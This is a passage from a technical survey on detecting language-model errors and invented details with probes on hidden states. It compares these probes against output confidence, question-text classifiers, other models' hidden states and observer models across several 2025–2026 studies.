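hidden score = (1/m) Σ_i ln λ_i

matrix entropy = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i, where q_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

The hidden score is higher when the hidden states fill a larger volume, and matrix entropy is higher when they spread more evenly across directions. The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each alteration, with the three subjects mixed and the best layer chosen for each entry.

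| Alteration to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Added doubt, such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with inconsistent numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Early ending | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The statistics detect irrelevant answers well but false ones poorly. Answer length may explain much of the results in the last two rows. Each statistic moves one way when repetition makes an answer longer and the other way when an early ending makes it shorter. Matrix entropy, for instance, tends to rise with the number of tokens.

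Wrong numbers were easier to detect within some subjects. The hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.69 for history and 0.53 for counting, yet only 0.57 for all three together. Its typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. If every wrong answer in one subject scores above every right answer in another, the reverse comparison between those subjects will usually go the wrong way, so pairs that mix subjects average about 0.5. With three subjects of equal size, a third of the pairs come from within one subject and two thirds mix two. The expected AUROC is

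(0.92 + 0.69 + 0.53 + 6 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.57

which matches the observed value. The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, against observed values of 0.56 and 0.60.

Mixing can also raise an AUROC, as it did for margin on questions about languages and continents. In *Grounding Probes*, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled data but averaged 0.859 within tasks. A pooled AUROC can therefore overstate or understate how well a detector separates right from wrong answers to similar questions.

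Yeats and colleagues removed the shift between subjects by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and calculated the statistic for all six versions. If f is the statistic for the original answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the altered versions, the normalised score is

(f − μ) / σ

A correct answer should stand out from its altered versions more than a wrong answer does. On the smallest errors, normalisation raised the attention score's AUROC for mixed subjects by 34 points to 0.89, and raised the AUROC of the other two statistics by 40 points to 0.96.

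The gain is large, but the test suits the method unusually well because every answer is a number. When the model's answer is slightly wrong, one of the altered versions may be correct. Suitable alternatives are harder to choose for a person's name or a paragraph. The method also resembles choosing among seven candidate answers, so the obvious baseline is the probability the model assigns to each candidate, normalised in the same way.

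### Invented names in long answers

Long chatbot answers may mix correct and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each name, date and citation in the training answers. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 responses, most of them long answers and the rest answers to TriviaQA questions.

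The next table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, followed by those for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains prompts that call for detailed factual answers, HealthBench contains medical prompts, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The training data did not include HealthBench or MATH. The adapter probe trains extra weights inside the network, so the linear probe is the better test of what unmodified hidden states contain.

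| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.88 |

The linear probe did as well on medical answers as on LongFact, which is good evidence that it transfers to a new subject. Its success on MATH is more surprising because the training labels covered only names and similar details. The probe's lead over entropy is largest in long answers, where entropy may be high even when the model knows the facts. For example, a model listing famous chemists can choose among many correct names. On trivia questions, which usually have one answer, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on the smaller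 model.

On TriviaQA, entropy's AUROC fell from 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.84 for the 70-billion-parameter model, while the linear probe's rose from 0.92 to 0.95. This would be consistent with output confidence becoming less informative and hidden states more informative as models grow. But these are only two models, from different releases, and another output measure improved with size on MATH. The AUROC of perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own tokens lower probability, rose from 0.71 to 0.78.

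For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes transferred better from long answers to trivia than from trivia to long answers. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, and training on more trivia did not close the gap. Most of the studies above trained their probes on short answers or single statements, so those probes may do worse on ordinary chatbot responses than their published scores suggest.

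Errors in the labels limit how precisely anyone can measure the probes' performance. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia text, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The process also labelled details as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so a probe could score higher by flagging obscure names that were correct.

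Even the adapter probes caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers when they were allowed to flag 10% of correct ones. In an answer with 90 correct details and 10 invented ones, they would flag about 7 invented details and 9 correct ones. On questions from SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues also stopped Llama-3.3-70B from answering when a probe's score was high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method is not yet practical for general use.

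## Comparisons with outputs, question text and other models

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting what the model knows, or only that a question is hard. Almost anyone could guess from the questions alone that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the mayor of a French village. Researchers therefore compare probes with controls that have no access to the model's own hidden states.

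| Control | What it uses | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | The words of the question, and sometimes of the answer | Hard topics, recent years, telltale wording |
| Popularity | How well known the subject is | Obscure names |
| Question type | A category such as "capitals" or "spouses" | Subjects the model is weak in |
| Another model's hidden states | A second network's processing of the same question | Difficulty that any capable model would register |
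| Combined output baseline | Token probabilities, repeated samples, the answer and the prompt together | Doubt that is already visible from outside |

Even simple controls can be strong. Wikipedia page views alone, for example, came close to Cheang and colleagues' best probe at detecting unassociated errors.

### What the question text predicts

Many test sets mix easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Wrong answers then mostly concern recent events, so the year in the question is enough to predict them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, weakened the link between year and error by including 153 obscure questions about earlier events in a set of 784. For example, Qwen3-1.7B gave the wrong answer when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars (the correct answer is Rod Steiger).

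Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and compared them with four text classifiers. The simplest classifier used only the words of the question, and the one with the most information also used the question's subject area and intended difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers with accuracy 2.4 percentage points above the strongest classifier's on all questions and 3.0 points above it on questions about earlier events. It was 2.5 points below the classifier on obscure questions alone, which serve as a rough control for popularity. All three differences are within the variation between test folds, so this model's hidden states added little or no predictive information beyond the question text.

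The probe was better than the text classifiers at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, its lead was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

The output may carry much of the same signal as the hidden states. When Kazei passed the Qwen probe's direction through the output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, all the refusals and only three of the wrong answers started with a typical refusal word. A rule based on the first word alone would classify 95% of the sample correctly. Kazei's baselines used only the question, so they did not include this word.

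The weak result on correctness does not hold for every model. Kazei repeated the test on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the probe's lead, in percentage points, over the strongest text classifier.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, refusals removed | 20.8 | 17.7 |

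Size can't explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests the cause is Llama 3's training, in which developers taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the model families differ in many other ways.

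Even when a probe beats these text classifiers, the information it uses could also be in the question text. Kazei acknowledges that a better classifier could probably extract more from the question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used stronger controls on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model solved logic puzzles, and the probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer.

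On the first set of puzzles, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.515 and the probe had 0.758. On a second, harder set, adding hidden states to token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.053 and its confidence interval included zero.

To rule out question difficulty as the explanation, Kirin also paired right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. A simple word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe had detected more than difficulty, but the extra information was also available in the text. Much of that information seems to concern how soon the model reached its answer. It reached the wrong answer sooner in most pairs, and in the rest the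 probe was close to chance. On grade-school mathematics problems, the probe picked the right answer in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

### Another model's hidden states

A text classifier may fail to recognize a hard question because it contains little factual knowledge. A second language model contains much more, so its hidden states are a stronger control. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained some probes to predict its errors from its own hidden states and others to predict the same errors from another model's. If the probes trained on a model's own states are more accurate, those states may contain "privileged knowledge", the paper's term for information about the model's correctness that an outside observer lacks.

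The probes read the last token of the question at every fifth layer, before the model answered. Three of the datasets (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) test factual knowledge, and two (MATH and GSM1K) test mathematics. The researchers also tried an embedding model, which turns text into vectors without generating any.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its errors little or no better than the best alternative. The exception was Gemma, whose own states scored about 0.02 AUROC higher on factual questions. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors, so its advantage may come from representing questions better.

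Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding some self-knowledge. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The invented example below has the same 80% agreement. Both probes predict whether model A's answer is right, and the probe on B's states does so by detecting whether B knows the answer.

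| Question | A's answer | B's answer | Prediction from A's states | Prediction from B's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
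| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

On questions 5 and 6, where the models disagree, the probe on A's states is correct about A both times and the probe on B's states is wrong. The overall scores don't show this advantage, because each probe is correct about A on eight of the ten questions.

The researchers therefore trained their probes on all questions but scored them only where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, each model's own states now did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper gives the advantage as about 5%, which appears to mean that using a model's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score of 1.

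A model's own states have only a small advantage in AUROC. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as another observer, the three original models' own states had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 averaged across layers, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08. Qwen3-32B's own states had an advantage of about 0.02 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka.

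The probes were also close to guessing on these questions. On TriviaQA, Gemma's states led the best other model's by 0.034 AUROC, which was 6.8% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect 1. This implies a score of 0.50 for the other model's states and about 0.53 for Gemma's. The same calculation for all nine combinations gives AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 for a model's own states, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. Most of what these probes detect on ordinary factual questions can therefore be detected from another model's states.

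Scoring only disagreements also puts the other model at a disadvantage. In the invented example, B's states give exactly the wrong prediction about A on questions 5 and 6, because B knows the answer when A does not. Part of the measured advantage may come from this reversal. That part would still be evidence of privileged knowledge, since B's states could make the probe wrong in this way only if they reflected what B itself knew. But it would exaggerate how much A's states add to what a neutral observer could predict.

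In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage, even where the models disagreed. On GSM1K they did clearly worse than the best other model's states, though each comparison involved only about 140 to 220 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mainly on its structure, which any model can detect, while recalling a fact depends on what the particular model has stored. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and appeared at around layers 10 to 15, where recall would be under way. The timing of the measurement may also matter, because a probe at the end of the question cannot detect mistakes the model makes later, in up to 2,048 tokens of working.

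Another control tested how much the probes' performance depends on a question's subject. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence starting "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Familiarity with the subject could therefore account for much of the signal, although the nouns also reveal the type of question.

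### Adding hidden states to all the output information

A monitor that can read hidden states can usually also read the prompt and the model's output. For its designer, the relevant measure is the incremental gain, the improvement from adding hidden states to everything else:

gain = AUROC(output, prompt and hidden states) − AUROC(output and prompt)

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the identifier task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to supply its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it includes a number that does not exist, so a real number for the wrong entry passes. The other task consists of multiple-choice questions. The baseline combines five blocks of information:

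1. the identifier or letter the model chose
2. surface features, such as length and format
3. the text of the response or of the chosen option
4. confidence signals, including token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
5. the prompt

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each of the five blocks and another to combine their scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states at 70% of the network's depth.

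| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states are a much better detector on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but they add far less to the baseline because Qwen's baseline AUROC is already 0.989. The maximum is 1, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011. Improving the probe made little difference for the same reason. When Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a statement that it exists, the AUROC of Qwen's hidden states rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only to 0.0043.

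Dividing each gain by the distance between the baseline and 1 makes the results look more similar across tasks. The gain from using hidden states was 14% of that distance for both models on identifiers. On multiple choice, it was 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama.

The baseline on the identifier task is high partly because the catalogue number alone gives an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The same numbers can appear in both training and test answers, so a classifier could memorise which ones are invented. In another test, the researchers divided the catalogue numbers into five groups and tested one group at a time. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.81 and the gain rose to 0.029, about the same as on multiple choice. However, this test used different labels. The researchers also could not measure performance on entirely new identifiers, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of their records.

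A weak baseline can make hidden states look much more useful than they are. Without the confidence signals, the AUROC of Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.57, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.03 to 0.26, even though the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Llama usually explained its choice, and strengthening its baseline with the text of those explanations reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

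The gains on multiple choice are still clearly above zero in both models, so hidden states add information to a fairly complete set of outside information. The researchers also planned to measure the gain on identifiers at different confidence levels, to see whether hidden states help most with confident errors, but a fault in their processing of the token probabilities prevented this.

### Confident errors on financial questions

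In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested hidden states on confident errors. Wang gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B excerpts from company filings and asked questions that required a calculation, such as a percentage change. This task depends more on finding and combining numbers in a document than on recalling facts. Wang sampled eight further answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. On the main dataset, FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

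The next table gives AUROCs for detecting these errors among confident answers. The output scores are P(True), which is the model's own assessment of its answer, and three measures of token probability. One probe reads the hidden state before the model starts its answer, and the other averages the hidden states over the whole answer, including the working.

| Model | Best output score | Four output scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
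|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe on the answer beat the combined output scores by 0.11 to 0.16. The gap was largest when the model found the right numbers but calculated incorrectly, or gave the result the wrong sign. If reviewers could check only 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, they would find 40% of its confident errors using the probe's ranking, compared with 25% using the combined output scores.

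These leads are much larger than the gains that Li and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ. Wang looked only at unanimous answers, which tend to have high token probabilities, so output scores vary less among them. On all FinQA answers, adding the probe to the combined output scores raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09, close to the gains on multiple choice. Wang's baseline was also narrower because it did not include the text of the question or the answer.

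Wang did not test a text classifier or another model's hidden states, so it is hard to tell what the probe detected. In a pilot on 800 FinQA questions, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625. That copy had learned nothing from training, so the probe must have relied on surface features of the text. The probe that read only the question and the filing also achieved most of the full probe's lead, so much of the signal may come from differences in question difficulty. The FinQA results therefore show that a probe on hidden states can catch confident errors that the usual confidence scores miss, but not that hidden states contain privileged knowledge. So they don't contradict the lack of a self-advantage in mathematics, where the comparison was with other models instead of with output scores.

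The advantage may also be specific to the dataset. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the probe outperformed the best output score by 0.06 to 0.12, but each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, and two of the three confidence intervals for the difference included zero. When probes trained on one dataset were tested on the other, their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually did worse than the output scores available there.

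### Observer models that read the finished answer

In *Masked by Consensus*, the second model received only the question. If an observer model also processes another model's answer, the observer's hidden states may reveal an error in that answer, even without any information about the other model's knowledge.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in text written by Mistral-7B. The classifiers used either Mistral's own hidden states or those of the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B as it read the same text. The best area under the precision-recall curve was 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's. A perfect detector would score 1, and random flagging would score about 0.005 on this data.

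This is weak evidence that the observer was better. The test contained only 57 such tokens, the researchers trained each classifier once, and Mistral's own states did better with two of the five types of classifier. Still, the observer nearly matched Mistral's own states with a quarter of the parameters. In another comparison, Gemma 2 2B's hidden states reached 0.471 on text generated by SmolLM2, while SmolLM2's own reached at most 0.380.

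*Grounding Probes* is a larger test. Four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters read responses by six other models, together with the passages the responses were supposed to draw on. Probes on the observers' hidden states detected unsupported content with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one of the six models out of the probe's training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. The paper does not include a comparison with the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses.

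These results are compatible with the small self-advantage on factual questions because the tasks differ. An observer with the source passage can check a response against it, so what the writer had stored is largely irrelevant. Without a source, the observer has to know the fact itself or recognise that the writer probably did not know it.

In the same experiment, the researchers also compared hidden states with output where self-knowledge plays no part. They asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as its score. The AUROCs were 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.166 below those of the probes on the same observers. A gap between hidden states and output is therefore not in itself evidence that a model knows something about its own errors. Some of the gap in this experiment reflects training, since the probes learned from 15,090 labelled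 responses, while the observers answered a single untuned prompt without examples.
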